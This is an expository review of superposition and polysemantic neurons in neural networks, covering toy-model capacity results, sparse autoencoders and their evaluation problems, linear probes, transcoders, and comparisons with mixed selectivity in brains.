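| Only f₁ | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only f₂ | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel out and the layer's output is the same as when neither is active. This happens on 0.25 per cent of inputs, or about 2.6 per cent of those on which at least one feature is active.

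For a general probability p, the average squared error for each feature is p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p). The share of a feature's variance that the readout explains is therefore

R² = 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.75 for p = 0.2, about 0.95 for p = 0.05 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. As the features become sparser, the readout of both gets closer to perfect, even though they share a single dimension.

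Without the ReLU, sparsity would not help. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v and its covariance with f₁ is v. The squared correlation between h and f₁ is v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2, so the best linear readout explains half the variance of f₁, whatever the value of p. With p = 0.05, this readout is h/2 + 0.05. It gives 0.55 when only f₁ is active, 0.05 when neither feature is active and −0.45 when only f₂ is active. f₁ is 0 in the last two cases, but a sloped line must give different answers for h = 0 and h = −1. A researcher who used only a linear readout would therefore underestimate how well the layer represents the features.

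The network could instead give f₁ the whole dimension and ignore f₂. If it always reads out f₂ as zero, its total squared error averages p, compared with 2p² when the features share the dimension. With p = 0.05, the error is 0.05 without sharing and 0.005 with it. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the network that ignores f₂ reads it out as its average value instead of zero.

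### What the small networks learn

Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the networks stored the two most important ones along separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, they stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important. At 90 per cent, they stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

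In a pentagon, overlaps can be positive as well as negative. If the directions have length 1 and one feature is active with value 1, its two neighbours receive signals of 0.31 and the other two features receive −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative signals. A bias of −0.31 would remove the positive ones too, but it would also lower the readout of the active feature from 1 to 0.69.

No readout can recover some combinations of features. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The ReLU readout recovers any one of them exactly if the other two are zero, but if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero. The layer's activity is then the same as when no feature is active, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

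A layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Small amounts of interference from many active features add up, which limits how many features the network can use at once. A theorem by Garg and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, covers features read out by one fixed linear map. For a given accuracy, the required layer width grows roughly with the square of the number of features active together, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Such a layer can therefore represent very many features if few of them are active together.

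A later neuron can detect a single feature by combining several polysemantic inputs. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If both are active, the image probably contains a car wheel. A later neuron for cars could add the two signals and activate only when the total passes a threshold that neither input reaches alone.

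Storing features is easier than computing new ones, and the evidence on computation is more mixed. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network could calculate the absolute values of several features in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a different task, in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that the network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without it.

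In a follow-up, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the network on the corrected task. With squared error, it still handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So a shortage of neurons does not always lead to mixing. It also depends on which errors training penalizes most.

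### Feature capacity

A network that cannot give every feature its own dimension has to decide which ones share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a problem of dividing a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. It is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and falls as the overlaps grow. For two opposite directions of equal length, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For the three directions at 120 degrees, it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and in a pentagon it is 2/5. In each case, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions the features occupy, and the total can never exceed the width of the layer.

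Extra capacity for one feature therefore has to come from another. Training reduces the loss (the total error) most by giving capacity to the feature that would benefit most. If a little more capacity would help one feature more than another, training should move capacity to that feature until the benefits are equal or the feature has a whole dimension. So in the best solution, features can share dimensions only if a little more capacity would help each of them equally. A very important feature stops at a capacity of 1, the maximum, even though it would still benefit more than the others. A feature that would benefit too little gets no capacity.

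Scherlis and colleagues calculated the exact division for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and nᵢ is the squared length of its direction. The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The left-hand sum penalizes the network for representing features too weakly or too strongly, and the right-hand sum penalizes interference. k is the features' kurtosis, the average of their fourth powers, which is large if most values are near zero and a few are extreme. Sparse features have a high kurtosis, so interference matters less for them relative to failing to represent them at all.

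When the features' kurtosis k is above 3, the best solution gives a feature a full dimension if its importance exceeds a threshold λ, which depends on the available capacity. A feature with an importance below 2λ/(k − 1) gets nothing, and one between the two thresholds gets a fraction of a dimension. Suppose λ = 1 and k = 21, which is roughly the kurtosis of a feature that is zero 95 per cent of the time and otherwise equally likely to be +1 or −1. Features with an importance above 1 then get their own dimension, those below 0.1 get nothing, and one with an importance of 0.55 gets half a dimension. If k were 5 and λ stayed the same, only features with an importance between 0.5 and 1 would share dimensions. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

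These formulas depend on the task and on the features being independent, but the overall pattern is more general. Elhage and colleagues' networks, which used ReLUs and were trained on a different task, also represented each of the most important features in its own dimension and did not represent the least important ones. Features of intermediate importance shared dimensions if they were sparse enough.

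A feature with a capacity of 1 has a whole dimension to itself, but it can still be spread over many neurons that also respond to other features. This is because rotating all the feature directions together leaves every capacity unchanged.

### How much superposition explains in language models

Researchers differ on how well established superposition is. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it "a widely accepted explanation" of polysemantic features, while Barez and colleagues write that it is still a hypothesis in large language models. The small networks prove that superposition can occur and that sparse features make it worthwhile. But any of the three causes could produce a polysemantic neuron in a language model, so finding such a neuron does not show that superposition is the cause.

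To show that a layer uses superposition, a researcher would have to find more features than the layer has dimensions, show that their directions overlap, and recover the features' values from them. This is easy in small networks where the experimenter chose the features and can read their directions from the weights. In a language model, researchers have to discover the features first. They use methods such as sparse autoencoders to look for them, but Barez and colleagues note that these methods can find understandable features even when there is no superposition.

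The count also depends on what one accepts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues treat "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture, but say they have no fully satisfactory definition. They provisionally define a feature as a property of the input that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, a definition they call slightly circular. It also assumes that mixing would disappear in a large enough network, which is doubtful if some of the mixing is a by-product of training.

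Real models provide some indirect evidence. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2023 work by Gurnee and colleagues on the Pythia family of language models, in which small groups of polysemantic neurons jointly gave a clean signal for a single concept. Features spread over shared neurons would produce this result, but so would rotated features.

Other evidence comes from how language models improve with size. Liu and colleagues (2025) used a small network to predict that, if features overlap strongly, a model's loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as its width m grows. Measurements from open language models fit this prediction. But Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and applies only to the last step, where the model turns its activity into predictions about the next token. A model usually has far more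 possible tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap there. The analysis does not cover the intermediate layers, where researchers have found the polysemantic neurons that the theory was meant to explain.

Researchers may also overestimate how much neurons mix features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 per cent of neurons in the language model GPT-2 with the highest activations for each of the two classes in IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. More than 60 per cent of the selected neurons were the same for both classes, compared with the 30 per cent expected by chance. But both classes are about films, so a neuron that responds to the word "actor" would be selected for both even if it responds to nothing else.

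Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied a similar problem with ambiguous words. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and about rivers might represent the word itself rather than two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa tested nine language models with 407 words that have at least two meanings. For each word, they compared the neurons' activity in pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither.

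In all nine models, sentences with the same word but different meanings produced more similar activity than sentences with different words but the same meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. The researchers measured the influence of the word itself with the ratio

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither),

where each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. A ratio of 1 would mean that the word accounts for all the overlap, and 0 that word and meaning matter equally. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the later ones, as one would expect if the model gradually works out which meaning applies.

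When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard measures of polysemanticity to their sentences, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron had a word in common. This figure would probably be lower for ordinary text, because the sentences were chosen for their ambiguous words. It also counts pairs of inputs, not neurons. When the researchers corrected the scores of GPT-2's neurons for shared words, they reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the neurons that the standard measure had flagged. They call this a conservative estimate, because the correction covered only the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word.

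Most of the flagged neurons therefore still seem to mix features, but the study cannot show whether superposition is the reason. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Superposition is still a good explanation for language models in particular, because text contains a huge number of rare features, and the small networks developed superposition under those conditions. The evidence for the rest of the argument is still indirect.

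### The polytope objection

All of these explanations assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity. Black and colleagues object that directions leave out the effect of nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. If a direction stands for a feature, doubling the activity along it should strengthen the feature without turning it into a different one. This is true in a purely linear network, but in a network with ReLUs, doubling the activity in one layer can change the direction of the activity in later layers.

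Suppose a feature with strength s feeds into two later neurons, A = ReLU(s) and B = ReLU(s − 2). At strengths of 1 and 2, their activations are (1, 0) and (2, 0), which point in the same direction. At strengths of 4 and 10, they are (4, 2) and (10, 8), so the direction turns towards B's axis as the strength rises above 2. If B represents another feature, strengthening the first feature then also changes which features are represented. Black and colleagues saw this in an image classifier, which classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up a layer's activity.

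They propose describing a network by regions of its activity space instead. Each ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary, so that the neuron is on at one side and off at the other. Two neurons can divide the space into four regions, and many neurons divide it into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the same neurons are on, so the layers that follow act as a single linear map plus a constant. A direction can then keep its meaning inside a polytope and change it at the boundary. For example, the imaginary neuron for cat ears, car wheels and clock faces would indicate a car wheel in regions where the dumbbell neuron is also on, and probably something else where the dumbbell neuron is off.

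In experiments on image classifiers and language models, Black and colleagues report finding groups of polytopes with a single meaning, even where directions had several. They also found that boundaries between polytopes tended to reflect boundaries between meanings.

This is a strong objection to the claim that a direction means the same thing at every strength and in every context. It is a weaker objection to superposition, which already depends on nonlinear functions. With two features in one dimension, for example, the ReLU separates h = 1 from h = −1. A defender of directions can also reply that they are reliable only within the range of activity that normally occurs. Black and colleagues accept that some directions have a clear meaning and that researchers have learned a great deal from them. They also admit that polytopes are much harder to reason about, partly because their number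 grows so quickly with the number of neurons. But they object that the theory of directions does not specify where the reliable range ends.

Some features may not correspond to single directions. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions, although nobody knows how common this is. Superposition does not require every feature to be a direction, but exceptions make it harder to test. Suppose a layer represents a single feature, an angle, as a point on a circle in two dimensions, like Kriegeskorte and Wei's pair of neurons. A researcher who looked for one direction per feature might find 12 of them, one for every 30 degrees, and wrongly conclude that 12 features share the two dimensions.

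## Can single features be recovered from mixed units?

If a network's neurons mix features, researchers can try to train a different network whose neurons don't, or they can keep the network and look for the directions along which its features vary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts at both by the AI company Anthropic. For the first approach, Anthropic trained some networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

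Bricken and colleagues explain the failure with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. Training a language model minimizes its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty, but the best it can do in the other contexts is give each of their three tokens a probability of 1/3. Its loss is then ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can narrow every context to two tokens and give each a probability of 1/2, which lowers the loss to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two contexts, so Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to change the network and looked for directions instead.

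### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition is useful only if few features are active at once. It may therefore be possible to find a set of directions, called a dictionary, and reproduce the layer's activity on any input as a weighted sum of just a few of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder turns the layer's activity h into a longer list of numbers z, and its decoder uses these numbers to rebuild the activity from the dictionary's directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

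z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c.

Training adjusts the encoder's weights U, the directions, and the constants b and c to minimize the average of

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The squared difference measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the activity. The rest is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which discourages the autoencoder from using many directions at once. Shi and colleagues call the entries of z "latents" instead of features because researchers are still trying to find out whether they match the network's features.

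Suppose two rare features share one dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and the dictionary contains the directions +1 and −1. The decoder can rebuild h = 1 from z = (1, 0) or z = (3, 2). The penalty is λ for (1, 0) and 5λ for (3, 2), so training favours (1, 0), where only the latent for f₁ is active.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are active. In this example, the loss for a single active latent is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Some newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values for each input, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent.

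To label a latent, researchers look for what the texts that activate it have in common. With large dictionaries, they often have a language model write the label, then test whether a model can use it to predict which other texts activate the latent. To test a latent's effects, they set it to zero (ablation), or raise it or fix it at a high value (steering), then put the altered activity back into the network and see how the output changes.

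### Six claims about a feature

These tests support different conclusions, so Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that researchers can make about a feature.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some readout of the activity predicts the feature better than a guess made without it |
| Accessibility | A specified type of readout, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value accurately |
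| Identification | The method finds the feature's own direction |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces its activity |
| Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the route the researchers propose |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes that researchers did not use to develop it |

Claims further down the table are more demanding, but evidence for one doesn't automatically support those above it. For example, a reconstruction could preserve a network's behaviour while using different directions from the network's own. Saying that a dictionary contains the network's own features is a claim of identification.

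### The first dictionaries for language models

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on eight billion samples of activity from a 512-neuron layer in a small language model. The autoencoders had dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and the researchers focused on one with 4,096.

One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training text. Arabic script accounted for 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Ablating the latent made Arabic text less likely, and fixing it at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic text. The researchers trained a second network from different random weights and found a latent whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91.

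They chose such examples partly because a computer can easily recognise Arabic script. To judge more typical latents, one of the researchers scored how understandable latents and neurons were without knowing which was which. The samples covered the full range of activation, because some polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest responses. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, Anthropic's language model Claude used descriptions of the units to predict which tokens each one made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance would give 50 per cent.

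Replacing the layer's activity with its reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, which is partial evidence that the reconstruction can do the same job as the original activity. The latents also reflect more than patterns in the text. When the researchers shuffled the network's weights and trained another autoencoder, many of its latents responded to single tokens, and they could not make much sense of the others.

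In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries on activity from the middle of the model. The largest had about 34 million latents, and roughly 12 million were still active after training. The researchers interpreted some latents by hand, then used automated scoring to check more. The latents they described included ones for deception, dangerous content and vulnerabilities in computer code. Changing selected latents altered the model's output as expected from their labels.

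This is evidence that the model uses the latents they changed to produce its output. But Shi and colleagues note that the published examples were chosen from the interventions that worked, and the researchers adjusted the strength of each intervention by hand. Successful steering also does not show that the researchers have found a feature's direction, because a direction that only partly overlaps with it can change the output in the expected way.

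### One feature, several latents

Bricken and colleagues found that latents tended to split as the dictionary grew. If a dictionary contained the network's own features, a larger one should add features that the smaller one missed and leave the rest unchanged. In one case, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, became three. One of the three responded to single digits within such strings, which helped the model predict what came next, so splitting can reveal a real distinction.

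A dictionary can also split a feature that has no finer distinctions within it. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated 100-dimensional points from two round clusters, so the data had only two underlying features. For every value of λ up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Makelov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 small, a dictionary spread a feature with only two possible values over at least ten latents, which responded to small, mostly separate groups of inputs with no obvious meaning.

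Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents could be basic units by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, using about four latents for each. They concluded that many of the original latents were combinations of simpler concepts. They analysed only the dictionary's directions, so the result does not show which of the two dictionaries is closer to the network's own features.

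In absorption, a latent for a general feature is inactive on some inputs that have the feature, because a more specific latent represents it instead. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "is the word *short*", where the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The word *short* has both features, so the layer's activity is w₁ + w₂. A dictionary that matched the network's features would use two latents, with a total penalty of 2λ. If the latent for *short* instead has the direction w₁ + w₂, it can reconstruct the activity by itself with a penalty of λ. If the dictionary's directions must have length 1, the penalty is √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, which is still less than 2λ. The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, but in the last two the latent for "starts with S" is inactive on a word that starts with S.

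Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not respond to *short*, while a latent specific to that word did. Ablating the specific latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the specific latent's direction. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 across their dictionaries, although the tests covered only first letters.

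Making dictionaries smaller doesn't solve the problem, because a dictionary with too few latents can have lower error if it merges features that tend to occur together. Chanin and colleagues call this effect hedging. No dictionary size therefore seems right in general.

### Different starting points

Training starts from random weights, so researchers can also check whether two runs produce the same latents. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each. For 94 per cent of the latents in one, they found a latent in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This is a fairly loose match, since cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.

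Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) studied which latents reappeared across independent runs. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the next token. The unstable latents mattered less individually and mostly responded to rare features of the text's surface form. But as a group, they tended to occupy the same lower-dimensional part of the activity space in every run. The runs may therefore have captured the same information but divided it into different directions, just as one can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper.

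The stability of latents across runs also depends on the training method. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained some dictionaries to preserve the model's output instead of its activity, and these contained different latents after each run. When they also required the dictionary to preserve activity in later layers, the latents were stable. Even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that the dictionary had recovered the model's features, because the same error could occur in every run, such as absorbing a general feature into more specific latents.

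### Activity that the dictionaries leave out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activity, so they may have missed up to about a third of it. Larger dictionaries miss less, but there may be a limit. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share u of the variance with

u = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317),

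where n is the number of latents. The formula gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents, 22 per cent for a million, and never less than 18.6 per cent. That limit lies beyond the sizes they measured, and another method might do better.

The unexplained activity has some structure. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the variation in its size from the layer's original activity, and larger dictionaries tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. When Marks and colleagues (2025) traced a model's latents, they found that leaving out the unexplained activity severely disrupted the model's behaviour. A short list of understandable latents can therefore seem to explain a behaviour that also depends on activity nobody has interpreted.

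Some of this activity may not be sparse. Features that vary along curves, such as years and days of the week, are also hard to capture with a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B covered such curves with many latents, each responding to a limited range of values, much like neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves. Among the latents for years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit.

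### Dictionaries that hardly learn their directions

When a network's features are unknown, researchers have to judge a dictionary by indirect measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores on these measures mean that a dictionary has found the right directions.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of at least one latent. When all features were equally common, a widely used design called BatchTopK explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three features, while the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features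 were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on activity from Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained versions whose decoder directions or encoder weights stayed fixed at random values. In another version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows the scores the researchers highlight.

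| Measure | Fully trained | Random or near-random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions in predicting activation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of one latent in detecting a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The high scores for reconstruction and editing come from the version whose directions could change a little, but even this limited change could let the dictionaries learn a good deal. A direction can turn by 37 degrees and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. If it starts at right angles to a feature, that turn can bring it to a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. With completely fixed directions or encoder weights, the share of variance explained fell to about 0.6, and the BatchTopK editing score fell to roughly the same level.

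In one comparison of concept detection, a single latent from a dictionary whose directions stayed fixed during training did as well as one from a fully trained dictionary, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The encoder of the fixed dictionary also still learns when to activate each latent, which may help. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that training found the directions the network uses.

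Other studies cast doubt on labels and scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. People found a pattern in 80 per cent of these sets, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Chanin (2026) used artificial data to test a popular score for how well dictionaries separate concepts. On this score, a dictionary with 4,096 of the true directions and their exact values ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

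Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not sparse autoencoders in general. More demanding tests can detect the effect of training. Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing a few latents could make GPT-2 small behave as if it had read a different sentence. Trained dictionaries did this much better than one with fixed random directions.

### Comparisons with supervised probes

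A linear probe is a simpler way to find a feature's direction. Researchers label examples by whether they have the feature, then fit a weighted sum of the layer's activity that best predicts the labels. Unlike an autoencoder, a probe can find only features that someone has already named.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder latents help in difficult conditions, such as few examples, wrong labels, or new data that differ from the training data. They trained one set of probes on latents and another on the original activity. Probes on latents did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. Adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve the results.

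Some other studies have reported better results for latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to how the methods are compared. Latents can seem better if researchers combine them over a whole text but let the ordinary probe use activity from only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes use the whole text too, the apparent advantage of latents shrank.

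The gap also appears when researchers know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a test on artificial activity in which probes averaged an F1 score of 0.974 and the best autoencoder scored about 0.88. An F1 of 1 means that a detector makes no false alarms and misses nothing. Board games provide a more natural test, because a network trained on lists of chess moves must track the pieces to predict legal moves. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) scored how well the board could be rebuilt from such a network's activity. The best dictionary scored 0.85 and linear probes scored 0.98. A dictionary trained on a network with random weights scored 0.01, so the dictionaries found information the network had learned.

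Similar differences appear outside language and games. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a network that analyses signals from particle detectors. A probe could predict when the network's estimate of a particle's direction would be inaccurate, scoring 0.925 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No individual latent passed the researchers' tests for this task.

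These comparisons show that a linear readout could recover the information and that the dictionaries had failed to isolate it in single latents, but not that the network uses the probe's direction. In the chess study, probes scored 0.89 at predicting whether castling was still allowed even in a network with random weights, because the answer is related to the number of moves played.

A probe is therefore usually better for detecting a known feature. Autoencoders can suggest features that nobody had thought to look for, but Shi and colleagues point out that the benchmarks for named concepts do not measure this benefit.

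### Useful interventions

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that a latent may be useful even if it is not one of the network's basic units. Marks and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained to identify people's professions from text. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They found 67 latents in the language model Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier. A person read the latents' labels and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

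The researchers measured accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst. It rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent, but stayed at 24.4 per cent when they ablated 55 randomly chosen latents instead. In Gemma-2-2B, the same method raised it from 18.2 to 50.0 per cent. This is good evidence of causal use, because a person used the labels to choose changes that had the intended effect. But that person already knew that gender was the problem, and the researchers did not compare the method with a probe trained to find gender.

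Evidence on steering is more mixed. Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to make Gemma models write about 500 concepts and scored the results from 0 to 2 for fluency, following instructions and including the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Steering with the difference between average activity with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with autoencoder latents scored 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later got much better results from latents by using labelled examples to choose them, although prompting still did better. So some of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong latents, not from the dictionary itself.

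Better training can also correct known faults. Gao and colleagues (2025) found that up to 90 per cent of the latents in very large dictionaries stopped activating during training, and reduced this to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed the Matryoshka autoencoder to reduce absorption. Small groups of latents at the start of the dictionary have to reconstruct the activity without the later ones, so part of a general feature can't be left to more specific latents further along. For first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B, this reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while the share of variance explained fell by two percentage points. But the designer imposes this hierarchy, and the network may not organise its features this way. Matryoshka autoencoders were also among the designs that recovered few of the known features in Korznikov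 and colleagues' artificial data.

### Decomposing computations and weights

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how a network gets from one to the next. A transcoder is a sparse network that researchers train to imitate what a layer does to its input, instead of rebuilding the layer's activity. If latent i is active in an earlier layer, its direct contribution to latent j in a later one is

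zᵢ(dᵢ · uⱼ),

where zᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the network's activity, and uⱼ is the direction that latent j responds to. Only zᵢ depends on the input, so researchers can read the strength of the connection from the transcoders' weights.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this approach to trace how latents influence one another and the output in an 18-layer language model. Their transcoders spanned several layers and had 10 million latents in total. They added corrections for the transcoders' errors in reproducing the original activity, so the replacement model gave exactly the same output as the original for a given prompt. However, 39 per cent of the weighted influence passed through these corrections, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems that the transcoders capture the original model's mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the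 method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Tracing connections can still help researchers predict what a latent does. In a preliminary test from 2026, a language model was given three to five latents that responded to similar inputs and had to pick the one that would steer a text in a given way. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each latent, and 0.381 when also given the later latents that each one affected. Labels based on activating texts alone were thus a poor guide to the latents' effects.

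Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) decomposed a network's weights instead of its activity, dividing a language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple components. They trained the components to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the others was meant to leave the output unchanged. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many components, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. In the transcoders they tested for comparison, the number of active latents grew with the size of the dictionary.

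This stability suggests that the method is less prone to splitting, but it does not show that the network itself uses these components. The method only partly met the requirement about removing components. When the researchers searched for harmful combinations, they found sets of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output. The method has been tried only on networks far smaller than current commercial language models.

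## Is mixing in networks the same as mixing in brains?

Some researchers treat mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as two names for one phenomenon. Black and colleagues, for example, write that "mixed selectivity" is the neuroscientists' term for polysemanticity.

*Multilevel Interpretability* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) makes a more careful case for comparing brains and networks. In both, a few units each seem to represent one nameable thing, such as the Halle Berry neuron or a language-model neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Most units are much harder to interpret, probably because units and nameable features do not match one to one. Both fields have also shifted from studying single units to studying populations. The paper suggests that neuroscientists could use sparse autoencoders to separate features, and that network researchers could learn from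 neuroscience how mixing makes a system more flexible.

This exchange will work best if the same explanation for mixing holds in both systems. For that, both would need similar relationships between features and similar causes of mixing, not just units with similar-looking tuning.

### Related and unrelated features

Mixed selectivity can involve any features, but a polysemantic neuron's features are unrelated. MT neurons clearly have mixed selectivity, but it's doubtful that they are polysemantic, because direction and depth help to solve the same perceptual problems, such as judging which way a transparent cylinder is turning. Black and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. It is hard to think of a visual problem that requires combining those.

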